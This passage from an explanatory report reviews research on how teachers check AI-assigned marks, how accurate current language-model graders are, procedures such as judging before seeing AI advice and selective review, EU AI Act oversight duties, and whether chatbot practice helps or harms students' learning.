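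The contrast with Turkey could have several causes. ShaIA makes teachers think about their students first, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly asked for finished materials. The Bogotá teachers also received training, had an average of 20 years' experience and taught students with much more room to improve on the test. Training and other support cost about $830 per teacher, compared with $264 for the software. The researchers planned further tests for late 2026, after a full year of use, in a random sample of about 69 schools. Those results should give a much better estimate of the programme's effect, but they won't show how much the AI contributed, because no group received the training without the AI.

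## Do teachers notice when an AI's mark or warning is wrong?

Teachers who review an AI's marks tend to correct only part of an error, even when they can easily work out the right mark. One experiment from 2026 found this when the AI's score was wrong. In another, teachers marked a paper down because of a made-up warning that AI had written it. A much weaker study suggests that teachers also overrule an AI when it is right. None of the three studies involved marks that students actually received, and there is little evidence from real marking.

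### The same 5 out of 10, from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied how good the work was and whether teachers read that a colleague or an AI had scored it. In one version, four of the five answers were right and the work deserved 8, so the score was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right and the work deserved 2, so the score was too lenient. The teachers saw a list of which answers were correct, then entered the grade they thought the work should get.

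The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", which is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

Suppose a teacher sees the harsh 5, counts four right answers and raises the grade to 7. The gap is |7 − 8| = 1. A teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3, and one who gives 8 has a gap of 0.

| Version | Average gap, score from a colleague | Average gap, score from an AI | Adjusted difference (margin of error) |
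|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county and background. The raw averages differ by only about 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Still, an analysis of both versions together found that the label mattered more for harsh scores.

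The label also explains only a small part of why teachers did not fully correct the score. They removed about half of the three-point error in the harsh version and well under half in the lenient one, regardless of who had supposedly made it. This could be anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a number seen earlier. But some teachers may think that a student with one right answer deserves more than 2 for trying. To separate these explanations, researchers need a group of teachers who grade the same work without seeing any score. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered for autumn 2025, includes such a group.

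Because teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers, the experiment tested their willingness to overrule a score more than their ability to spot an error. A real marker has to find the mistakes first, probably while tired and with many other scripts to mark. Goulas and colleagues point out that this could make teachers rely on the AI more or make them judge for themselves. Each teacher graded only one piece of work under the experiment's conditions, in a survey that typically took seven minutes.

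### Trusting a marker they rated poorly

After grading, the teachers rated the AI or colleague that had given the score on qualities including ability, fairness and responsibility. On average they rated the AI lower than the colleague, yet they left its harsh scores unchanged more often than the colleague's.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness can look like competence. Teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but their opinion of the AI was about the same in both cases, so the AI's disadvantage on perceived ability was smaller when the score was harsh. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores, and perceived responsibility for nearly half. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap.

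This doesn't fully solve the puzzle. The researchers' explanation depends on the AI label raising perceived ability, but teachers still rated the colleague higher on average, even though the AI's disadvantage was smaller. Teachers also gave their ratings after grading, so someone who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated its source more highly to justify that choice.

Another possibility is that teachers doubt an AI's sympathy more than its accuracy. About three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral questions, such as how an AI would treat a student who had been ill. One teacher wrote that AI lacks emotional flexibility but is "fair and accurate in science subjects". A teacher with that view might see a harsh score from an AI as strict but correct, and blame the same score from a colleague on a bad mood. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why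 the AI also got lower ratings for ability.

The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who felt confident with technology, widening the gap on harsh scores by 0.44 to 0.53 points in each group. The effect was small and could be due to chance among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and maths teachers, and those less confident with technology. The margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, so the groups may not differ. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference, which doesn't fit the older finding that novices trust automation too much and experts too little.

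The result for confident users does fit a larger experiment outside education. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors in place. Those who disliked AI wrongly changed more of its correct labels, but they were more accurate overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the experiment had 2,784 participants and that they also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. Marking software could easily have the same problem, because a teacher can accept a mark with one click but must decide on a better one, and perhaps rewrite the comment, to change it.

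### A warning about authorship that lowered marks for logic

A school may also use software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper on online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from a fictional detection program that put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. In half the cases, four sentences in the paper appeared in red, with an invitation to review them. These sentences were stock phrases without obvious errors.

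| Report | Mark (0–100) | Language (1–7) | Originality (1–7) | Logical structure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.39 | 4.49 |
| 7%, red sentences | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.19 | 4.37 |
| 87%, no red | 60.6 | 4.05 | 2.89 | 3.53 |
| 87%, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.12 | 2.89 |

Without highlighting, the higher percentage lowered the average mark by 12.7 points. Highlighting sentences in red lowered the mark by 9.0 points with an 87% report, but by only 1.4 points with a 7% report, which could be chance. The three quality ratings showed the same pattern. A separate 1–10 rating of overall quality showed a similar one, but there the difference in the effect of highlighting between the two reports could be chance (*p* = .074).

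Du and colleagues think the warning about authorship affected teachers' judgement of quality in two steps. First, the percentage made teachers suspicious before they started reading. Even with no highlighting, their average rating of how likely it was that AI had written or helped write the paper rose from 2.2 to 5.9 out of 7. Teachers then read the paper looking for confirmation, which the sentences highlighted in red seemed to provide. With a 7% report, the highlighting clearly lowered only the rating for language, the quality most closely tied to individual sentences. With an 87% report, it also lowered the ratings for originality and logical structure.

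A teacher could reasonably give less credit for originality if a chatbot supplied the ideas. A lower rating for logical structure is much harder to defend, because an argument's logic doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the teachers may not have reconsidered the argument at all. Their answers to the nine quality questions were so closely related that many may have been repeating one overall impression, or punishing suspected cheating on every scale. Either way, the student gets a lower mark for the same argument because of a made-up number about authorship.

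Teachers who saw the 87% report were also more willing to ask for revisions or an explanation of how the student had written the paper. This makes more sense than lowering the mark, since an explanation might clear the student. But the experiment recorded only what teachers said they would do.

The effect is almost certainly smaller in ordinary teaching. The 12.7-point difference is about 2.5 SD, so the average teacher who saw 7% gave a higher mark than about 99% of those who saw 87%. Real reports often give less extreme figures, and teachers usually know something about the student. Only 16 participants had ever used detection software. The study also had no group without a report, so part of the difference could come from teachers giving higher marks because the 7% report reassured them.

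The researchers excluded 18 of the 232 responses, and one possible reason for exclusion was rating the paper highly while also judging that AI had probably written it. That could have removed teachers who resisted the warning. But the exclusions can't account for the result, because even if all 18 had belonged to the 87% group without highlighting and had given the paper a 73, the difference would still have been about 9.5 points. However, a single paper of middling quality is limited evidence of how teachers would treat a very good one.

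### Overruling an AI that is right

Teachers can also overrule an AI that is right. Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, studied medical teachers who used a ChatGPT-based tool to classify exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The tool had matched the experts' classification on 95 of 100 test questions. When teachers went against it, their final answers were right only 29.4% of the time. Lopes and colleagues call this overconfidence.

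The evidence for that is weak. The 29.4% matches the record of a single teacher, who kept their own classification in 17 cases and was right in 5. The only other teacher with detailed results kept theirs in 3 cases and was right in 1. These cases came only from questions where the teacher had already disagreed with the expert. Since the expert's answer was supposed to be the standard, it is unclear how the teacher could be right in any of them.

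A low success rate among objections doesn't necessarily mean that a teacher is bad at catching errors, either. Suppose an AI classifies 100 questions and gets 5 wrong. A teacher catches all 5 errors but also rejects 12 of the 95 correct classifications. Only 5 of the teacher's 17 objections are right, which is again 29.4%. The objections still lower accuracy from 95% to 88%. The experiment in which trained tutors judged praise is much better evidence of under-reliance.

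### How accurate is AI marking now?

Accepting an AI's marks does little harm if they are nearly always right, but on university essays they are often wrong. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 on 761 real psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three models pushed marks towards the middle. They were fairly accurate on work that human markers had marked in the low 60s, but they gave First-class work (70 or above) about 12 points too few and work below 50 about 12 points too many.

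Some of this gap would also appear with a second human marker, because an exceptionally high mark is partly luck. Suppose marks average 63 and one marker gives an essay 75. If two markers' marks have a correlation of 0.7, the second will give such an essay about 71 on average. With a correlation of 0.47, the lowest that Corsi and colleagues quote from earlier research on comparable marking, the second would give about 69. The AI models together would give about 64, so chance in the human marks explains only part of their error.

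This pattern is a problem for teachers who check the marks. The models err harshly on strong essays, and the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when scores were too harsh. The models err leniently on weak essays, and those teachers corrected lenient scores the least, whether the scores were attributed to an AI or a colleague. A second AI wouldn't be much of a check, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated.

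The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that AI gave the same degree class as human markers to 63% of essays from Cambridge but only 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. It suggests this may be because marks at Manchester Metropolitan varied more widely. But according to Corsi and colleagues' own analysis, the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two universities. A model's good result at one university is therefore a poor guide to its results at another.

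Newer models don't necessarily mark more like people. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) compared seven models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on 56 student projects, each marked out of 100. GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the assistants', Claude Opus 5.5's 41 points below and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 10 points below. These three models still ranked the projects in roughly the same order as the assistants, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.74. The assistants may have been generous, and the models had no record of whether the students' code ran. A teacher would probably notice a 48-point error but could more easily miss a 10-point one.

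Alexander also planted errors in copies of one project. When the main finding was wrong, the average mark fell only from 95% to 92%, and three of the seven models didn't lower their marks at all. Under the marking rules, invented data should get zero. Six models gave it zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. Small deductions can be correct when an error affects only one of many criteria, but a teacher who looks only at the total would have little reason to suspect that the main finding was wrong.

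AI tends to mark more accurately when a question has a definite answer, though not reliably. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that the AI's totals on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with human totals and were 0.68 marks higher on average. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), most AI runs on two computer science exams did at least as well as a human grader. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) reports much worse results on 28 discrete maths exams that required proofs and working. The best models matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of questions, and average errors in the total ranged from 8 to 18 points. Errors fell for all six models when they were told to give more credit for partly correct reasoning.

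The direction of the error also varies. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that, on national school-leaving essays marked out of 27, an older model, GPT-4.1, gave the older students marks nearly 5 points too high, while some other models gave the younger students marks that were too low. A teacher who has learned to expect low marks from one model could easily adjust the next model's marks in the wrong direction.

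An AI's mark can also be affected by the teacher's own mistakes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that AI markers can rely too heavily on the reference material they receive. If a teacher's model answer contains a mistake, the AI may mark students down for correct answers, and its marks will look right to that teacher.

Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, found that two widely used marking tools varied considerably in the marks they gave when identical texts were resubmitted. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested were very consistent, but they mostly repeated the same errors. A teacher who runs an essay through the AI again and gets the same mark therefore learns very little about whether the mark is right.

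### Overrides in real use

Logs from working systems show how often people change AI marks, but not how often those marks are wrong. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) describes an AI marker on Studitory, a study platform with over 5,700 registered students. In about five weeks it processed 3,166 answers, and users overrode 92 of its marks (2.9%). If the AI was wrong on 3% of answers, users could have caught nearly every error. If it was wrong on 10%, it made about 317 errors and users corrected at most 29% of them. The logs don't show which of these is closer to the truth, or whether users who left a mark unchanged had checked it.

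A lack of student complaints doesn't show that the marks are right either. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), AI totals on programming tests differed from staff totals by about 4 points on one test and by 10 to 18 points on three others. A class of 24 students didn't ask for any regrading after four AI-assisted assessments. This offers some reassurance, but a student given too many marks has no reason to complain, and one given too few may not realise it.

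Researchers often avoid the problem by not showing markers the AI's marks. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an AI marked the work of 296 students, but the students received only the teaching assistants' marks. This protected the students from the AI's errors, but it also meant the study couldn't show whether the assistants would have caught them. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered experiment, comes closer to ordinary marking by giving teachers real handwritten scripts. Some teachers mark without AI, some use an ordinary chatbot, and the rest use an assistant the researchers designed to be either fair or harsh.

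## Which procedures help teachers catch an AI's errors?

In the main trial so far, preservice teachers resisted bad AI advice better when they recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice. Schools can also have a person mark only the answers that the AI is likely to mark wrongly, which works if that person marks them better than the AI does. Explaining the AI's output doesn't seem to help on its own, though it may help people who also find out whether they were right.

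### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this independent-first procedure on 240 preservice teachers at one Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's, so someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

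One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class discussions but took notes, finished tasks and took part in other ways. The experts judged that silence alone is weak evidence of low engagement. The misleading recommendation was to treat the silence as disengagement and call on students at random, which many teachers might find sensible.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The independent-first group chose a plan and a reason, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The recommendation-first group saw the recommendation alongside the scenario, answered, and could then reread and revise. The third group had no AI. Both AI groups saw six recommendations that agreed with the experts and six that contained a deliberate teaching error. Yan drafted all twelve with GPT-4 and edited them so that those with errors sounded as professional as the rest.

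| Final answer | Own judgement first | AI's recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: wrong in some other way | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Sound advice: right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Under misleading advice, they were 1.15 (53.5/46.5) for the independent-first group and 0.59 (37.3/62.7) for the other group. The first is about 1.9 times the second, and Yan's adjusted odds ratio is 1.912. The independent-first group was right only 1.4 times as often, however (53.5% against 37.3%). The odds ratio for copying the bad advice was 0.403, which corresponds to people copying it 45% less often.

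Compared with the no-AI group, the odds ratios for a correct answer under misleading advice were 0.577 for the recommendation-first group and 1.125 for the independent-first group. Working back from either ratio gives an accuracy of about 51% for people without AI. Misleading advice therefore lowered the recommendation-first group's accuracy by around 14 percentage points, while the independent-first group did about as well as people without AI. With sound advice, both groups did roughly 15 points better than people without AI. These comparisons are approximate because the groups didn't all get the same prompt to review their answers.

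Judging first may lower scores when the advice is sound. The two groups' scores were only one point apart in that case, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.821 corresponds to a loss of four or five points. The two figures probably differ because the groups weren't equally good on the questions they answered beforehand. The loss could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from about 12 points worse to 3 points better. Yan says the trial wasn't designed to show that the two procedures are equally good when the advice is sound.

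A small loss matters because real AI advice is usually right more than half the time. If judging first loses one point when the AI is right and gains 16 when it is wrong, it helps overall until the AI is right about 94% of the time. With a loss of four and a half points, that threshold falls to 78%, and with a loss of 12, it falls to 57%.

People in the recommendation-first group were also largely unaware that the advice had misled them. When the advice was misleading, people in both AI groups were about 70% confident on average, although one group was right 54% of the time and the other 37%. A procedure that relies on teachers to slow down when they feel unsure would probably miss many of these errors.

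The independent-first group worked out an answer, committed to it and then saw the advice, and we can't tell which of these steps helped. The trial also used multiple-choice questions, and two weeks later the groups' scores on new scenarios without AI did not clearly differ. Still, Yan's trial provides a comparison that the Chinese essay-marking experiment lacked, because every teacher in that experiment marked first.

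In this trial, the group that judged first spent slightly less time than the group that saw the recommendation first, perhaps because the second group had an extra review step. In marking, however, judging first loses most of the time the AI might have saved, because the teacher has to read every essay to form an independent view of it and the AI acts only as a second marker.

### Sending only the doubtful answers to a person

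Selective review keeps some of that saving. A school accepts the AI's mark when some measure of its reliability is above a chosen threshold, and sends the other answers to a teacher.

Suppose an AI marks 1,000 short answers. It is confident about 600 and marks 98% of those correctly, or 588. It marks 78% of the other 400 correctly, or 312, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If a teacher marks those 400 instead and gets 92% of them right, or 368, the total rises to 956, or 95.6%. If the same teacher would mark 96% of the 600 easier answers correctly, marking all 1,000 alone would give 94.4%. This is an example of synergy, because the AI and teacher together are more accurate than either alone.

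The gain is the share of answers sent to the teacher multiplied by the teacher's advantage on them:

0.40 × (0.92 − 0.78) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points.

If the teacher also gets 78% of the doubtful answers right, marking those 400 answers doesn't improve the total. At 70%, the total falls to 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. This could easily happen when the answers are hard for everyone. In the praise experiment, tutors working without AI did no better than guessing on the responses the AI got wrong. The teacher's accuracy might also fall if the AI's mark is on the screen, so schools should probably hide it until the teacher has entered their own.

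*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* tested several rules for deciding when to accept marks given by OpenAI's o4-mini, using 13,616 answers from an exam at ETH Zurich. One rule accepts a mark only if the AI awarded at least a certain share of the available points. The researchers chose this rule because earlier studies suggested that AI marks right answers as wrong more often than it marks wrong answers as right. The table shows the results per 100 answers, treating the teaching assistants' marks as correct.

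| The school accepts the AI's mark if it gave | Sent to a person | Too harsh and accepted | Too generous and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of points | 0 | 24 | 14 |
| At least half the points | 53 | 5 | 12 |
| Full points | 73 | 0 | 5 |

The half-points rule removes most of the AI's marks that are too low but hardly any that are too high, even though people mark more than half the exam. For example, the AI gave full points for a chemical equation whose charges didn't balance. The rule suits a school that mainly wants to avoid marking students too low, but not one that also needs to know which students understand the chemistry.

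The human marks aren't perfect either. In one case, a student wrote Ti, the symbol for titanium, where the correct answer was Tl, for thallium. The AI marked the answer wrong, but the human assistant gave it full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting.

Another rule uses a statistical model to predict how many points each student should get on each question from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. A person checks any mark that differs from the prediction by more than half the available points. For example, if the model predicts that a strong student will get 90% of the points and the AI gives 20%, a person checks the mark. The rule accepted 85% of the AI's marks and brought students' totals closer to the human totals. But the AI's marks matched the human ones exactly only 64% of the time, the same as with no rule, so the rule seems to catch marks far from the prediction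 but miss smaller errors.

I would also expect this rule to be unfair to weaker students.

If the model predicts that a weak student will get 20% of the points and the AI wrongly gives 0%, the school accepts the mark because the gap is small, even if the answer was perfect. Students who have just improved are most at risk of this error.

The simplest rule is to divide questions by type between the AI and people before marking starts. The AI matched the human mark exactly on 80% of long written answers and 74% of short ones, but on only 33% of questions where students drew lines on a graph. People can therefore mark the graphs and drawings, for a reason everyone can understand.

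Selective review may save less money than it seems. The researchers put the cost of human marking for the 296 students at about $2,250, and the cost with AI at $1,225 if people still mark half the answers. The lower figure assumes that the answers left for people take no longer than average to mark, which is doubtful. It also leaves out scanning, which cost the equivalent of $1,400 in senior staff time, more than the saving. A department that already scans its exams would save more.

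Any threshold also leaves some errors undetected. In the invented example, the AI is wrong on 12 of the 600 answers it marked with high confidence. To detect such errors, the school has to check, and a teacher could do this by marking a random 100 of the 600 without seeing the AI's marks. About two disagreements would fit a 2% error rate, whereas ten would suggest that the threshold is too low or that the teacher is also making mistakes.

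### Explanations work better with an answer key

In the praise experiment, reading the AI's reasons made people more likely to accept its verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people need feedback to learn which reasons to trust. They re-analysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, noting whether participants learned the correct answers during the task.

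The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, range −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its range of −0.18 to 0.48 is also consistent with no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

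This pattern is promising, but feedback may not have caused it. Only ten of the 74 papers reported experiments that gave people feedback, and only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. None of the papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. They include the experiment on beer reviews and law school questions, where the mistakes made by people and the AI already favoured synergy. Berger and colleagues did find an effect in the same direction when they controlled, one at a time, for the other features that the original review had considered.

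In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, people learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had information that showed its accuracy. Teachers rarely have that information, because they don't later learn an essay's correct mark. A department could provide it through a practice set of 20 or 30 scripts whose marks experienced markers have agreed on. Teachers would mark each script, see the AI's mark and reasons, and then see the agreed mark. After ten scripts, a teacher might notice that the AI takes off points whenever a student skips an obvious step.

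Better-written reasons aren't evidence of better decisions. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (Li and Su, 2026) describes an experiment in which 269 German preservice teachers practised diagnosing students' difficulties. Feedback from ChatGPT improved their justifications more than fixed expert feedback did, but it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their diagnoses.

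### A useful comment with the wrong mark

An AI can find a real mistake and still misjudge how serious it is. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared an AI with teaching assistants in a course at a private US university where students write mathematical proofs. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system using OpenAI's o3-mini each marked the same 30 answers to a five-part problem.

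The two human markers agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The AI agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the AI agreed with either of them only 33%.

Often the AI had correctly noticed a mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, or for using a different method from the instructor's. These are judgements about what the course expects, and the AI had only the marking rules and a model solution. A newer AI might do better, especially if the instructor included the course's conventions in the instructions.

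The AI's comments did better than its marks. Thirteen other assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them. Where both human markers had left a comment, the AI's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, compared with 25 for the graduate's and 15 for the undergraduate's. In the other 13, the assistants preferred to start from scratch. They liked the AI's detail when a proof had major errors. When neither marker had left a comment, usually because there was little to say, the assistants preferred writing their own to using the AI's, by 60 to 52. They complained that the AI wrote too much about correct work.

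These rankings reflect what assistants liked and don't measure what helped students learn. But they suggest a sensible division of work, in which the AI points out a possible error and the teacher decides whether it is an error and how many marks to deduct. A teacher can check "line 4 doesn't follow from line 3" by reading two lines, which is quicker than checking a score of "6 out of 10".

### When is a check worth the time?

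Even a good check can cost more than it saves. As in the earlier formula for a team's accuracy, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *p* and *q* are the teacher's chances of ending up right when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Let *m* be the minutes a check takes, and *h* the harm of one wrong mark, measured as the minutes of teacher time a school would spend to prevent it. A check is worth making when

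[(1 − *a*)*q* − *a*(1 − *p*)] × *h* > *m*.

The first term in the brackets is the error rate times the catch rate, and the second is the share of correct marks that the teacher makes wrong. In the example of 1,000 answers, the teacher raises accuracy on the doubtful ones from 78% to 92%, so the value in the brackets is 0.14. If each check takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong mark is equivalent to more than about 14 minutes of the teacher's time. That is probably true of most work that counts towards a grade.

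Only 2% of the AI's marks on the 600 confident answers are wrong. A teacher who catches half of those errors and never changes a correct mark to a wrong one has to read 100 answers, taking 200 minutes, to correct one error. If the same teacher also spoils 1% of the correct marks, the new errors nearly cancel out the corrections, and checking is worthwhile only if the harm from one error is equivalent to more than 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of the teacher's time. Checking every answer is therefore a poor use of a teacher's time unless some of the errors are very serious, such as a missed sign that a child is in danger.

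The same calculation works for judging first. Suppose the AI is right 78% of the time, and judging first adds three minutes to each decision. With the raw percentages from Yan's trial, it prevents about 3.6 wrong decisions in every 100 and causes about 0.8. It is then worthwhile if avoiding a wrong decision is worth nearly two hours of the teacher's time. This might justify it for a final grade or a decision to move a student to a lower set, but not for a practice quiz.

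Sometimes a teacher should not use the AI. Li and Su note that it offers little benefit when checking its output takes more time than it saves. Schools also shouldn't leave all these decisions to individual teachers marking late at night, because checking takes the teacher's time while missed errors mostly harm students. The same principal-agent problem arises with lesson plans.

### What European law will require

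The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some of the software that schools use. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use by then generally face these duties only if their design later changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate duty for systems intended for public authorities, so software in state schools may not stay exempt.

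Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how its output is used. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that proposes marks as high-risk if those marks contribute to a final grade, but not tutoring software that only gives feedback. Owen's algebra program would therefore fall outside the rules unless his teacher used its reports to set his grade. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, so a school can't avoid the rules by having a teacher approve each mark.

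The draft exempts some tools that check teachers' finished marking for odd patterns, which at least lets the teacher judge first. It also says that checking homework for plagiarism doesn't count as high-risk exam monitoring. Software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote might be exempt on the same grounds, even though made-up reports of that kind lowered marks in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

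For covered systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the supplier must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* page says that the organisation using the system, such as a school, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

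These requirements are reasonable, but the experiments suggest that people can meet them and still miss many errors. The Greek teachers were free to change the scores and had a list of which answers were right, yet they removed only about half of the error in the harsh score. No experiment described here tested whether a warning about automation bias improves marking. It might, but Yan's participants, when given misleading advice, were still about 64% confident, on average, in their wrong answers.

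Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A school decides whether teachers see the AI's mark before choosing their own and how many scripts they must finish by a deadline, and both could easily matter more than a warning in the supplier's user manual. Article 14 of the Act requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces.

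*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that setting clear standards for effective oversight remains difficult. A school could start by mixing 20 wrong AI marks into a practice set and counting how many its teachers correct. If they correct 12, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. This estimate is crude, but it is much more informative than a signed form confirming that every teacher has heard of automation bias.

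## Does practice with AI improve what students can do without it?

Students usually get more right while an AI is helping them, but trials have found mixed effects on how they do without it afterwards. In Turkey, high school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam than students who had practised without it. In two university experiments, students who studied a new topic with AI did better on a test they took without it. A much larger trial in Tennessee found a small gain at most.

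### The trial that found harm

Much of the debate started with a trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They first reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, then published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

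The researchers assigned every class to one of three groups. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions contained the practice problem and told it to act as a tutor, but didn't stop it from giving answers. The third group had GPT Tutor, the same chatbot with instructions that also contained the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

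Suppose Owen is stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12 and types "What is the answer?", the most common message in the GPT Base group. GPT Base would write out a solution he could copy. GPT Tutor might ask him what the 3 multiplies, so he would still have to write the next line himself.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

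GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, with a margin of error from a 3% loss to a 30% loss. The 17% loss is 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. GPT Tutor had almost no effect on exam scores, but students who used it thought they had done better on the exam.

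Students who used GPT Tutor earned more than twice as many practice marks as the textbook group, on problems very like those in the exam, but scored no higher on the exam. The hints evidently helped them reach answers that they couldn't reach alone soon afterwards. The tutor's guardrails seem to have prevented the harm, but even with them, a high practice score is poor evidence of learning. Alp Sungu, a co-author of the study, says in an interview that the team tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*), so a better tutor might do more.

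GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. Students may have done badly on the exam because they had copied its bad methods, but the researchers think the main reason was that students used the chat to skip the work. The exam loss wasn't clearly larger for problems that GPT Base often got wrong. For a problem that it always got right, they estimate a loss of 3.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of the overall loss. This fits their explanation, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true loss on those problems could be zero.

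Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that may not remove the harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 adults worked on twelve fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, on which people who had used it did worse and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, puts the harm at about 0.42 SD across this series of trials and reports that it was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But three problems straight after losing the AI may measure frustration as much as skill, since most adults have met fractions before and some may have stopped trying.

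### Learning a new topic with ChatGPT

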